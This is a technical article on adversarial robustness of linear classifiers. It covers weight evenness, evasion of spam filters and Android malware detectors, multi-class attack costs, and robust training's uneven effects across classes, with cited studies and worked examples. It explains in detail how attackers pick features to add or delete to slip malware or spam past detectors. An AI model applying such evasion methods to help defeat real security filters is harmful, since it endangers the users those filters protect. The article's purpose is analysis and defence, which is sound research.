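Biggio and colleagues found a fairly clear relation between evenness and robustness, also in spam filtering. SpamAssassin's developers adjust its weights by hand because they don't trust the learned ones. On the 549 remaining tests, the cumulative measure was 0.60 for the hand-set weights, 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for an SVM. The hand-set weights were also much more robust than either learned set against an attacker with perfect knowledge. But Biggio and colleagues compared weights from quite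 different procedures, while the 200 classifiers of Zhang and colleagues may have differed little in evenness. If so, differences in their scores could easily have hidden the effect of evenness.

The relation had exceptions even in the earlier experiments. Averaging SVMs trained on random subsets of the words sometimes made the weights slightly more even. This helped against an attacker who chose words at random, but never against one with perfect knowledge. The advantage of SpamAssassin's hand-set weights also disappeared when the attacker had only a rough idea of which features mattered, and an attacker who chose features at random did more damage to the filter with hand-set weights than to the one with learned weights. Each flip of a randomly chosen usable feature lowers the score, on average, by the average weight of the usable features, however unevenly the total weight is distributed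 among them.

For a linear classifier with binary features, the hardness of evasion can be computed by sorting the weights once and then going through them once for each malicious input. Measuring evenness instead therefore saves little work, and is more useful for finding out why the hardness is low. Hardness is also an average, so some inputs can need far fewer edits than it suggests. For example, if three spam emails need 1, 1 and 10 edits to get through, the hardness is 4.

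How hard a filter is to evade also depends on its threshold, since a filter that blocks more legitimate mail is usually harder to evade. A fair comparison of two filters therefore requires thresholds that block the same share of legitimate mail. Zhang and colleagues set this share to 1% when they measured how much spam their filters still caught under attack.

### The weights the attacker can use

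When features are binary, an attacker can lower the score only by deleting features with positive weights or adding features with negative weights. If he can do only one of these, half of the sorted list of weights may be irrelevant to him.

Suppose a malicious app has six of ten binary features, and its author can add the other four but can't remove any. Classifiers C and D each have a bias of −9.6 and give the app a score of 2.4.

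| | Weights on the six present features | Weights on the four absent features | E of all weights | E of the usable weights | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +2 each | −2.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1 |
| D | +7 once, +1 five times | −1 each | 0.23 | 1 | 3 |

C is easier to evade than D, although its overall E makes it look safer. D's large weight of 7 lowers its overall E but doesn't help this attacker, who can't remove the feature. An attacker who could only delete features would need two deletions to evade C and one to evade D, so C would be safer against that attacker.

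The risk depends on the total of the usable weights as well as their evenness. If D's four negative weights were −0.5 each, their E would still be 1, but adding all four features would lower the score by only 2 and the app would remain blocked. So one should report the largest and total usable weight along with E. If there are no usable weights, E is undefined and the attack is impossible.

The weights an attacker can use also depend on the input, since a feature that one app lacks may be present in another. When the features are counts, as in the PDF detectors, the attacker can add occurrences of a keyword even if the file already contains it, up to any limit the detector sets on the count.

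### What supports a single decision

For one input, the product wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of feature j to the score. In the toy spam filter, "lottery" contributed 3.0 of the 5.1 points that the email's words added to the score, and "free", "offer" and "click" contributed the rest. The E of these four contributions is 0.43. For the same email without "lottery", E is 0.88. The weights are the same for both emails, but the decision on the first depends far more on one word.

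An attacker can tell from the contributions which words to delete, but not which words to add. The word "meeting" contributes nothing to the email's score because it is absent, yet adding it lowers the score by 1.5.

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) tests whether classifiers whose features contribute more evenly are also more robust. It uses the features of Drebin, an Android malware detector that records the presence or absence of more than a million items, such as permissions, system calls and network addresses. The simulated attacker knows the classifier and can only add features.

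They tested five classifiers: logistic regression, ridge regression (which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the weights), a linear SVM, a non-linear SVM, and Sec-SVM, which is a linear SVM with lower and upper bounds on its weights. They trained the classifiers on two collections of more than 120,000 apps each, one from 2010 to 2012 and the other from 2014 to 2016.

Melis and colleagues applied E and the cumulative measure to three kinds of explanation: the gradient of the score, Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, and the other two both give the contributions wⱼxⱼ if Integrated Gradients uses an input of all zeros as its baseline. They measured robustness by averaging e^(−loss) over attacks of increasing size. This average is close to 1 if the classifier still clearly recognises the altered app as malware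 and close to 0 if it confidently labels the app benign.

For the four linear classifiers, the rank correlations between this robustness and the cumulative measure of an app's contributions were as follows.

| Classifier | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |

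The relation is clearly weaker on the newer apps. With E instead of the cumulative measure, the correlation there for ridge regression is close to zero, at 0.08. The evenness of the raw weights is the same for every app, because a linear classifier uses the same weights for each of them. The non-linear SVM's gradient does vary between apps, and its evenness correlated negatively with robustness on the newer ones.

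These correlations compare apps under the same classifier, so they don't directly show which classifier is safest. The reason for them is also unclear, because the contributions come from features the app already has, whereas the attacker adds features it lacks. Against a linear classifier, the best features to add are nearly the same for every app, so an app's robustness should depend mainly on its starting score. The correlations may arise because apps with many similar contributions also tend to have high scores. The score is just as easy to compute as evenness, but Melis and colleagues don't test whether evenness predicts robustness any better.

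Two of their examples show that a higher measure does not always mean the attacker must add more features. For an app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, Sec-SVM's contributions had a cumulative measure of 0.73, and the attacker needed to add 31 features to disguise it. For an app from another malware family, the measure was only 0.63, but the attacker needed to add 39. E was also higher for the first app, at 0.66 compared with 0.53.

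## Why some classes are easier to attack or to imitate

The Android detectors only separate malware from benign apps, but many linear classifiers choose among several classes. In these classifiers, how easily an attacker can move an input from one class to another depends on how the two classes' weights differ and how far the input's own class outscores the other. The evenness of one class's weights is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can move inputs out of that class or into it.

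### Weight differences between classes

Write g_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k for the score of class k. For an input in class i, the lead over class k is g_i(x) − g_k(x), and an edit δ reduces that lead by (w_k − w_i)·δ. The difference w_k − w_i takes the place of w in the two-class formulas, so class k can't draw level with class i until the edit reaches the size

(g_i(x) − g_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_i‖_q.

The smallest such value over all rivals k is the robust radius.

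Take three classes with zero biases and the weights w₁ = (2, 2, 2, 2), w₂ = (5, 1, 1, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1, 3, 3). The input (1, 4, 1, 1) scores 14 for class 1 and 11 for each of the others, so class 1 leads both by 3. The difference w₂ − w₁ is (3, −1, −1, −1), so raising the first feature by 1 erases class 1's lead over class 2. The difference w₃ − w₁ is (−1, −1, 1, 1), so class 3 gains at most 1 per unit of change, and the attacker needs 3 units to erase the lead. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the required changes are much closer, 0.5 for class 2 and 0.75 for class 3, because the attacker can change all four features at once.

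The weights of a single class can't reveal this, because they aren't even uniquely determined. Subtracting 4 from every class's first weight lowers all three scores by 4x₁, which changes no decision and no cost. But class 2's weights become (1, 1, 1, 1), and their evenness E rises from 0.4 to 1. Class 3's become (−3, 1, 3, 3), and their E rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Class 2 had the least even weights before the subtraction, and class 3 has them afterwards. (If training penalises the squared weights of all classes together, it settles on the version in which the classes' weights for each feature add up to zero. That makes the weights unique, but the attacker still exploits only their differences.)

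For ℓ2 attacks, the direction of w_i − w_k matters as well. The distance x must move for class k to catch up with class i equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and w_i − w_k, plus a term for the biases. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the bias term and proves that the radius at x is largest when the weights of every class are multiples of x. A single linear classifier can't satisfy this for inputs that point in many directions, so the result is more useful for neural networks, which can apply different weights around each input.

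### A table of costs

We can compare classes by calculating the smallest perturbation that moves an input from each source class to each target class. The table lists the sizes of these perturbations for ℓ1 attacks on one input from each class.

| Source | Leads | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, input (1, 4, 1, 1) | 3 over class 2, 3 over class 3 | – | 1 | 3 |
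| Class 2, input (3, 2, 1, 1) | 5 over class 1, 8 over class 3 | 1.67 | – | 3 |
| Class 3, input (1, 1, 3, 2) | 3 over class 1, 6 over class 2 | 3 | 1.5 | – |

The lowest number in each row is the robust radius of that input. Class 1 has the smallest radius, so it is the easiest to attack. Each column lists the sizes of the perturbations needed to imitate one class, and class 2 is the easiest to imitate. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes a training method by Sun and colleagues intended to even out both kinds of difference between classes.

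Moving an input from class 1 to class 2 takes a perturbation of size 1, while moving one from class 2 to class 1 takes a perturbation of size 1.67. The weight difference has the same norm in both directions, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the leads, which are 3 for class 1 and 5 for class 2.

Moving the input from class 2 to class 3 takes a change of 3, because an attacker with a chosen target has to beat every other class, not only the current one. Class 3 starts 8 behind class 2 and gains 4 on it for each unit the first feature is lowered, so lowering that feature by 2 closes the gap. At that point, though, class 1 scores 10 and the other two score 9, so the classifier picks class 1. Class 3 starts 3 behind class 1 and gains at most 1 on it per unit of change, so the change must be at least 3, and lowering the first feature by 3 is enough.

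Reaching a chosen target class requires a change at least as large as the largest pairwise change, and sometimes larger. Suppose the target scores 1 below each of two other classes, and can catch up with one only through the first feature and with the other only through the second. Each pairwise change is 1, but the attacker needs a total change of 2. With continuous features and changes measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, linear programming finds the exact minimum and can account for limits on the feature values. On real data, one would fill each cell with the median required change over many inputs of the source class and report the smallest changes beside it, since an attacker may be able to choose the starting input.

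### Xiao, Stibor and Eckert's experiments

Some attackers care which wrong class the classifier assigns to their input. In *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012) give the example of a pharmaceutical advertiser whose spam goes through a program that sorts email by topic. He would rather have it filed under lifestyle than under politics, because it would find more customers there. They define the minimal adversarial cost of class k as the smallest distance from the attacker's original input to any input that the classifier assigns to k, where distance is a weighted sum of absolute changes. Their attacker can submit any input and see its label, but he doesn't know the weights. Unlike Lowd and Meek's attacker, he doesn't start with an example of a class he wants to reach.

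They prove that the minimum-cost disguise always lies on the surface of the target class's region. If every feature costs the same to change, and the source class's region lies entirely inside the limits on the feature values, at least one minimum-cost disguise changes only one feature. The theorem guarantees this only for the target class with the lowest cost to reach. In the last example, no change to a single feature would have worked.

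Taken literally, the condition about the limits fails in both experiments. One class among 20 has at most 19 flat boundaries, which can't close off a region in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the region always extends to the limits. The conclusion still holds if the best feature has enough room to change. Raising another class's score to match the source class's takes the least total change when only the feature with the largest weight difference between the two is changed. The class that needs the least change this way is the first whose score passes the source class's score.

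Their attack searches for such disguises. It varies one feature at a time, uses binary search to find the points where the label changes, and keeps the disguise that requires the least change so far for each class. It then starts again from these disguises and looks for ones that require less change. Xiao and colleagues limited the attacker to 10,000 queries and compared the size of the resulting changes with the true minimum, which they calculated from the weights.

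| | Newsgroup messages | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,505 documents on 20 topics | 210 images of 10 women |
| Features | 61,188 word counts | 100 principal components |
| Attacker's aim | make a for-sale notice look like another topic | make a suspect look like another woman |
| Average excess over the minimum cost | 0.79 | 0.51 |

An excess of 0.79 means that the disguises involved 79% more change than necessary on average, which is fairly good for an attacker with fewer than one query for every six words. Both classifiers labelled all their training data correctly, so their training accuracy did not reveal their vulnerability. Xiao and colleagues report that many of the disguised faces still looked like the suspect to a person. However, each feature is a principal component, so changing even one alters many pixels.

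The attacker also made larger changes for some target classes than for others. Xiao and colleagues plot the size of the changes separately for each target, with a scale that runs to 50 changed words for the newsgroups, but they didn't test whether concentrated weights caused the differences. The leads may also have differed between targets, and luck in the search may have contributed, because the plots show the disguises that the attacker found, whose changes exceed the minimum by varying amounts. Comparing the minimum changes with the leads and the largest weight differences would help to separate these explanations.

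### Two classes share one weight vector

With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so both share a single weight vector w, whose norm is the same whichever class the attacker starts from. If typical inputs score +6 in one class and −2 in the other, and ‖w‖∞ is 2, the inputs' ℓ1 radii are 3 and 1. Lowering the bias b by 2 would change the scores to +4 and −4 and make both radii 2.

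The spread of the scores matters as much as their average. Suppose both classes have normally distributed scores, with mean +6 and standard deviation 6 in the first class, and mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in the second. The classifier mislabels 16% of the first class and 2% of the second. An ℓ1 attack of size 0.5 moves every score by 1 and raises these error rates to 20% and 16%. An attack of size 1 raises them to 25% and 50%. The more vulnerable class therefore depends on the attacker's budget.

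The permitted edits can also make one class easier to imitate than the other. If an attacker can only add features, the weights he can use may be large when he disguises malware as benign but close to zero when he tries to make a benign app look malicious.

### Classes with different spreads

Robust training chooses the weights and intercept that minimise the error after the worst edit within a given limit, and it often helps some classes much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes of equal size. Robust training raised the error on unaltered cat photos from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on car photos only from 1.8% to 6.1%. Under attack, the robustly trained network misclassified 82.7% of the cats and 34.3% of the cars.

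This could simply be a side effect of lower accuracy overall, so they looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier on artificial data. Their two classes are equally frequent. Each of the d features is independent and normally distributed, with mean +η in one class and −η in the other. The standard deviation is Kσ in the first class and σ in the second, with K > 1, so the first class is more spread out. Since all features are alike, the best classifier gives them equal weights, with or without an attacker. With every weight set to 1, the best intercept for unaltered inputs is

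b = dη(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K√(4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + 2dσ² ln K/(K² − 1)).

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget ε smaller than η moves every feature by ε towards the other class. Robust training therefore uses the same formula with η − ε in place of η, which gives a smaller intercept. The boundary moves away from the narrow class and towards the wide one, because the attack shifts both classes' scores by the same amount, and that amount is more standard deviations for the narrow class.

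For example, suppose the features add up to +3 on average in the wide class, with a standard deviation of 2, and to −3 in the narrow class, with a standard deviation of 1. An attack moves each sum by 1. The formula then gives these errors:

| Training | Intercept | Wide class, unaltered | Narrow class, unaltered | Wide class, attacked | Narrow class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 11.0% |
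| Robust | 0.34 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 12.1% | 4.8% |

Robust training reduces the average error under attack from 9.6% to 8.5%, but only the narrow class benefits. The wide class has a higher error than without robust training, even under attack. Both classifiers have perfectly even weights, so the concentration of the weights can't explain the gap.

### Classes of different sizes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study normally distributed classes with the same spread, one of which is R times as frequent as the other. They allow any class means, any correlations between the features, and attacks in any ℓp norm. On unaltered inputs, the best standard and the best robust classifier misclassify the following shares of the small class:

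standard: Φ(−m + (ln R)/r)

robust: Φ(−m′ + (ln R)/s).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the large class, the sign in front of ln R flips. All the other quantities are distances in standard deviations of the score. Half the distance between the mean scores of the two classes is m for the standard classifier and m′ for the robust one. The full distance for the standard classifier is r, and the distance that remains for the robust classifier after an attack is s.

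Robust training affects the errors in two ways. It may change the direction of the weights, which makes m′ smaller than m and raises the error of both classes. It also has to allow for the attack, so s is smaller than r and the term with ln R grows, which raises the error of the small class and lowers that of the large one, because guessing the large class works better when the features separate the classes less clearly. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training always widens the gap between the two errors when R exceeds 1. The widening increases with R as long as the small class's error stays below 50%.

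In their worked example, four features have means of ±1 and 48 have means of ±0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change every feature by 0.75, and R, the ratio of the class sizes, is about 7.4. The standard classifier uses all 52 features and misclassifies less than 0.1% of either class. The robust classifier gives zero weight to the 48 weaker features, because the attacker could reverse their average effect, and it misclassifies half of the small class. If the classes were the same size, it would misclassify only 2.3% of each, so most of the small class's errors come from the intercept.

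These figures are for unaltered inputs, and one might accept them if the small class became safer under attack. It can become less safe. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, analyse n equally informative features with means of ±η and a standard deviation of 1. Under an attack of size ε, the error of the small class is

standard: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln R/(2√n η))

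robust: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln R/(2√n(η − ε))).

The second is always larger if R exceeds 1. With four features, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and R = 10, robust training raises the small class's error under attack from 34% to 56% and lowers the large class's from 5.8% to 1.6%. The large class has ten times as many inputs, so the overall error falls from 8.3% to 6.5%.

The result depends on the features being equally informative, because robust training then has no weak features to drop. In the example with 52 features, dropping the weak ones helps the small class about as much as the new intercept hurts it. Robust training therefore leaves the small class's error under attack at 93%, while it reduces the large class's error from 84% to 0.6%.

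The effect of robust training on the gap also depends on the shape of the distributions. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Cauchy distributions, in which extreme values are common. If one class is frequent enough, both classifiers assign every input to it, so robust training does not change the gap. If the class means are far enough apart, robust training narrows the gap.

They also trained linear classifiers on artificial normal data and on MNIST digits, with one class 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the other. Robust training widened the gap in every case, and widened it more when the sizes were more unequal. With a small neural network on CIFAR-10, robust training added almost nothing to the gap at ratios of 5 and 10, because standard training already misclassified nearly the whole small class. Cho and colleagues also found their effect in a network on CIFAR-10, where robust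 training left the smallest classes with lower accuracy under attack than standard training did.

Robust training doesn't widen every kind of gap. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained logistic regression to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared its predictions for men and women, two groups that each contain both classes. On unaltered data, the classifier predicted a high income more often for men, by 18.95 percentage points after standard training and 18.48 after robust training. An attack widened this difference by 4.9 points after standard training but by only 0.7 after robust training.

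### Narrowing the gap

If the two classes have equal spreads and their means are mirror images, an intercept of zero gives both classes the same error, with or without an attack. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the sign of the intercept in this case shows which class has the higher error. In the example with four features, a zero intercept lowers the small class's error under attack from 56% to 16% and raises the large class's from 1.6% to 16%. If attacks are split between the classes in proportion to their inputs, the overall error rises from 6.5% to 16%. But as the paper points out, an attacker can ignore the class frequencies and concentrate on the small class.

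Their method trains the classifier against larger edits to the small class than to the large one. For n equally informative features with standard deviation σ, the best intercept is zero if

(η − ε_small)² = (η − ε_large)² − 2σ² ln R / n.

With 16 features, η = 1, σ = 1 and R = 10, a training budget of 0.30 for the large class requires a budget of 0.55 for the small class. With only four features, no pair of budgets satisfies the equation, because the last term exceeds 1. The designer can still weight each error on the small class ten times as heavily, or set the intercept to zero by hand. Xu and colleagues propose a method for any number of classes. It limits how far each class's error may exceed the average and changes the weights of the classes in the loss during training.

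*Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) instead changes the training data, replacing the inputs with mixtures λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ of two inputs from the same class. Mixing preserves the class means but multiplies the variance by λ² + (1 − λ)², which is 0.5 when λ = 0.5. The classes then overlap less, so favoring the large class does less to reduce the total error. For classes with equal variances, the part of the intercept that comes from the class sizes shrinks by the same factor as the variance. In the example with four features, mixing with λ = 0.5 halves the intercept and lowers the small class's error under attack from 56% to 34%, but raises the large class's from 1.6% to 5.8%.

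Zhong and Tandon's proof is less convincing than the formula for the intercept. They calculate the errors on the mixed data, whose smaller variance alone lowers the errors, and they drop a term when they subtract one class's error from the other's. But the smaller intercept still narrows the gap between the classes' errors on unmixed inputs if the class means are mirror images of each other.

The test on CIFAR-10 used a neural network and a single-step attack, which is exact for a linear classifier but often weak against networks. Mixing reduced the worst class's error under attack from 12.4% to 8.9% with an edit size of 0.1, and from 12.7% to 3.8% with an edit size of 0.3. The average error with mixing was 4.8% for the smaller edits and 1.1% for the larger ones. Larger edits should be harder to withstand, so the attack may not have worked properly at that size. The result for the larger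 edits is therefore weak evidence that mixing protects the worst class.

Designers may also want to measure the gap in a classifier they have already trained. *GF-Score* (2026) notes that most of the remedies change the training, and it estimates each class's robustness without attacking or retraining the classifier. For a linear classifier, the robust radii of a class's inputs give its robustness directly, including the share of those inputs that an attacker with a given budget can push across the boundary.

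## Why training puts large weights on few features

Standard training often gives a few features much larger weights than the rest. These may be features that vary little, or one of several redundant features. A strong feature may also have kept the weights of weaker ones small, or the classifier may have fitted chance patterns in a small sample. The cause matters because more data can correct a weight that arose by chance, but not one that reflects a feature's low variance.

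### Features that vary little

Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in both classes. The best score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities, up to a constant. If feature j has means μⱼ⁺ and μⱼ⁻ in the two classes and variance σⱼ², it contributes

[(xⱼ − μⱼ⁻)² − (xⱼ − μⱼ⁺)²] / (2σⱼ²).

The terms in xⱼ² cancel, which leaves a constant plus xⱼ times the weight

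wⱼ = (μⱼ⁺ − μⱼ⁻) / σⱼ².

The best weight is therefore the gap between the means divided by the variance.

Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one feature and by 0.2 on another, and the features have variances of 1 and 0.01. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so each gap is two standard deviations wide and the features are equally informative. But their weights, each equal to the gap divided by the variance, are 2 and 20. Lowering the second feature by 0.2 takes 4 points off the score, as much as lowering the first by 2.

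One could ignore the variances and make the weights proportional to the mean gaps, but this costs accuracy:

| Weights | Error without an attack | ℓ2 distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | 7.9% | 0.20 |
| (2, 0.2) | 15.6% | 1.00 |

We can check whether low variance explains the large weights by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature within a class. It does if the products are much more even than the weights. Here both products are 2.

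An ℓ2 penalty normally keeps such weights small. In the example, the second weight contributes 400 of the total 404 in the sum of squares, so almost all of the penalty falls on it. If the designer divides each feature by its standard deviation before training, both weights become 2 and the penalty no longer provides this protection.

Tanay and Griffin saw the effect when they normalised each pixel of their images of 3s and 7s before training an SVM. The test error was only 1.2%, but when they converted the weights back to the original pixel scale, a few pixels near the edge of the image had much larger weights than the rest. An attacker could therefore change the class without touching the digit. They also tried whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels to equal variance. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in combinations that should have had none, and whitening magnified it.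 That classifier's test error was 1.5%, yet edits of length about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it.

### Features that repeat each other

If two features always have the same value and together need a weight of 2, any two weights that add up to 2 give the same scores. Every split fits the training data equally well, so the penalty determines how the weight is divided.

| Penalty | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, 0) |
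|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (sum of squares) | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute values) | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ (largest absolute value) | 1 | 2 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties are lowest when the features share the weight equally. The ℓ1 penalty is the same for both divisions, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. A small difference between the features breaks the tie. If the second feature is always 0.9 times the first, an ℓ1 penalty gives the weights (2, 0), while an ℓ2 penalty gives about (1.10, 0.99).

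An attacker can take 2 points off the score of a classifier with weights (2, 0) by lowering the first feature by 1. If the weights are (1, 1), the attacker has to lower both features by 1 to get the same drop. Spreading the weight makes the attack harder only if the attacker must edit the features separately. If one feature records the word "free" and the other records any word with the stem "free", deleting the word changes both, so the attack is no harder than before.

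To test whether a heavily weighted feature is redundant, one can remove it from the training data and retrain. If accuracy barely changes and most of the weight shifts to another feature, the removed feature was one of several near-copies.

### Strong features that leave others undertrained

Sometimes many weak features together duplicate a strong one, though none does so alone. In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) describe how a few strong features can then keep the weights of the weak ones too small. They recall an early neural network that learned to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. In training there was always a ditch on the right, and the network relied mostly on the ditch to steer. When the vehicle drove back with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side, although the edges of the road were still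 visible.

They reproduced the effect with logistic regression on artificial data. Ten independent features x₁ to x₁₀ follow a standard normal distribution, and the probability of the positive class depends only on their sum. An eleventh feature equals α times that sum plus a little noise, so for large α it almost determines the class probability by itself. They trained on 1,000 examples, removed the eleventh feature at test time, and averaged the results over 100 random data sets. Removing the feature made no difference when α was small, but accuracy fell sharply when α was large, even though the ten remaining features contained all the information needed.

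An ℓ2 penalty doesn't prevent this, although it divides the weight equally between identical features. Ignoring the noise, suppose that the strong feature has the weight w_S and each of the n weak ones has the weight w. The score is correct whenever αw_S + w = 1, and the sum of squares is lowest at

w_S = nα/(nα² + 1), w = 1/(nα² + 1).

With n = 10 and α = 1, the strong feature gets a weight of 0.91 and each weak one gets 0.09. An ℓ1 penalty gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and the others 0.

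Ten equal weights of 0.09 would still give the right class after the strong feature disappears, because their sum has the right sign. But with 1,000 examples, the chance error in each weight is roughly 0.1, about as large as the weight. The weak features therefore fail partly because their weights are small and partly because 1,000 examples are too few to estimate such small weights well.

Sutton and colleagues also tested a remedy on text, using conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression to sequences such as the words of a sentence. They trained two models on different, overlapping sets of features and averaged their weights. For finding names in news reports, the F1 score, which combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of names found, rose from 85.45% to 86.61%. For finding noun phrases, it rose from 94.34% to 94.77%.

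Training a single model on all the features could have produced the averaged weights but didn't, so the improvement must come from how the weights were learned. But this improvement doesn't show that the averaged model is more robust, because no features were missing from the test sentences. Averaging may also have reduced overfitting.

Globerson and Roweis removed features at test time. Their training method replaces each example's hinge loss with the loss after deleting the K features whose removal increases it most, which are those with the largest y·wⱼxⱼ. Training is still a quadratic program, so standard software can solve it. They compared the method with a linear SVM on 12 hard pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 training images per digit and deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The error of both methods rose with the number of deletions, but theirs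 rose less.

They also trained on 50 emails at a time from two collections. On SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, their method had the lower error even when they deleted nothing. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

These results support the warning against relying on single features, but they don't isolate undertraining as the cause. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM may have overfitted the small samples, which would explain why it did worse on complete emails. In their artificial example with one weight of 5, the other features couldn't replace the deleted one because all the features were independent. The large weight was correct, and deleting its feature would have hurt accuracy even if the other weights had been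 trained perfectly.

One can distinguish the two cases by removing the strong feature from the test data and measuring the error before and after retraining without it. If retraining restores most of the accuracy and spreads the weight over many features, the weights of those features were undertrained. If the error stays high, the strong feature carried information that no other feature has.

### Too little data and too weak a penalty

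Suppose an SVM spam filter wrongly gives a score of 2 to a legitimate newsletter about home brewing. The newsletter's hinge loss is 3. It contains the word "zymurgy", which occurs in no other training email, so a negative weight on that word lowers the loss and affects nothing else in the sample. With the other weights fixed, training minimises

½w² + C · max(0, 3 + w),

and the solution is w = −C, or −3 if C is larger than 3. When C is 0.1, the word gets a weight of −0.1. When C is 10, it gets −3, and a spammer who adds "zymurgy" to the toy email from the beginning lowers its score from 2.6 to −0.4. Detectors with very many features, such as Drebin, offer plenty of opportunities for this kind of fit.

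Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting is the same process in geometric form. They compare a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer and whose weight vector points along the line joining the two means. The angle θ between w and that line determines how far the data are from the boundary. If the classes are equally large, as *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* shows, the average distance on the correct side is

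½ · (distance between the class means) · cos θ,

with misclassified inputs counted as negative. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* also explains why the penalty affects the angle. The score of an input is ‖w‖₂ times its distance from the boundary. A strong penalty keeps ‖w‖₂ so small that no score reaches 1. Every example then has a hinge loss that falls linearly as its distance grows, and training maximises the average distance, which makes θ zero. With a weak penalty, ‖w‖₂ can grow until only misclassified examples have a noticeable loss. Training then turns the boundary in whatever direction reduces their errors, even if this brings it closer to everything else.

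A linear classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which the data barely vary and still classify most inputs the same way. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Turning the weight vector w from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, towards the second, changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class means differ only in the first direction, the same turn reduces the average distance to the boundary from 99% to 16% of its maximum.

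They then returned to their images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on the pure-noise images, so the lowest expected error is 2.5%. An SVM with a suitable penalty had a training error of 2.2% and an angle of 3°. An SVM forced to fit every training image had zero training error and an angle of 87°, and small edits that looked like random noise could fool it.

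Seven SVMs were trained on the 3s and 7s, each with a different value of C from 0.00001 to 10. As C increased, the tilt angle grew from 4° to 83°. Up to C = 0.01, where the test error was lowest, w turned mostly towards directions in which the digits vary a lot, and accuracy improved. Above that value, w turned towards low-variance directions, the training error approached zero, and the test error rose. Part of the tilt is therefore needed for accuracy, and the rest comes from overfitting.

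*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* repeats the experiment for every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images per digit and 81 penalty strengths. Again, the average distance was largest with a strong penalty, the training error was lowest with a weak one, and the test error was lowest in between. Tuning the penalty for test accuracy therefore avoids the worst tilt but doesn't produce the most robust classifier. The tilt also varies with the task, and is much larger for 7s and 9s, which are hard to separate, than for 0s and 1s.

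Two checks reveal overfitting. One is to train on separate halves of the data and compare the weights, since a weight that arose by chance will rarely appear in both sets. The other is to strengthen the penalty on large weights. If θ shrinks and the test error doesn't rise, the classifier didn't need the extra tilt.

### Tilt away from the true weights

The line between the class means isn't always the right reference for measuring tilt. In the example with the weights 2 and 20, the best possible classifier is tilted by 79° from that line, and more data wouldn't change that. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) instead measure the tilt from the true weights w*, which are the weights of the linear score that generates the labels.

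They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's decision but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged, so that the edit satisfies w*·δ = 0. Such an attack can exploit only the part of w that isn't a multiple of w*. With no bias, the smallest consistent edit in the ℓp norm has the size

|w·x| / min_ν ‖w − νw*‖_q,

where ν ranges over all numbers and q is the dual of p. For ℓ2 attacks, the denominator is ‖w‖₂ times the sine of the angle between w and w*. At an angle of 30°, a consistent attack needs twice the budget of an unrestricted one.

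Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish three error rates. The robust error is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the worst edit within the budget. The consistent robust error allows only consistent edits, and the consistent boundary error also excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. They calculate all three for normally distributed inputs when the numbers of features and training examples are both large and in a fixed ratio.

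With many features, even small edits can flip many labels. In one example, inputs have a typical length of 1 and the number of training points equals the number of features, d. An ℓ2 edit of about 1/√d is then enough to flip half the labels. With 500 features, that is about 0.045. More data reduces all three errors, and the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary robust error. But unless the true weights have a special structure, such as sparsity, no training method can completely remove the misalignment with a finite amount of data per feature.

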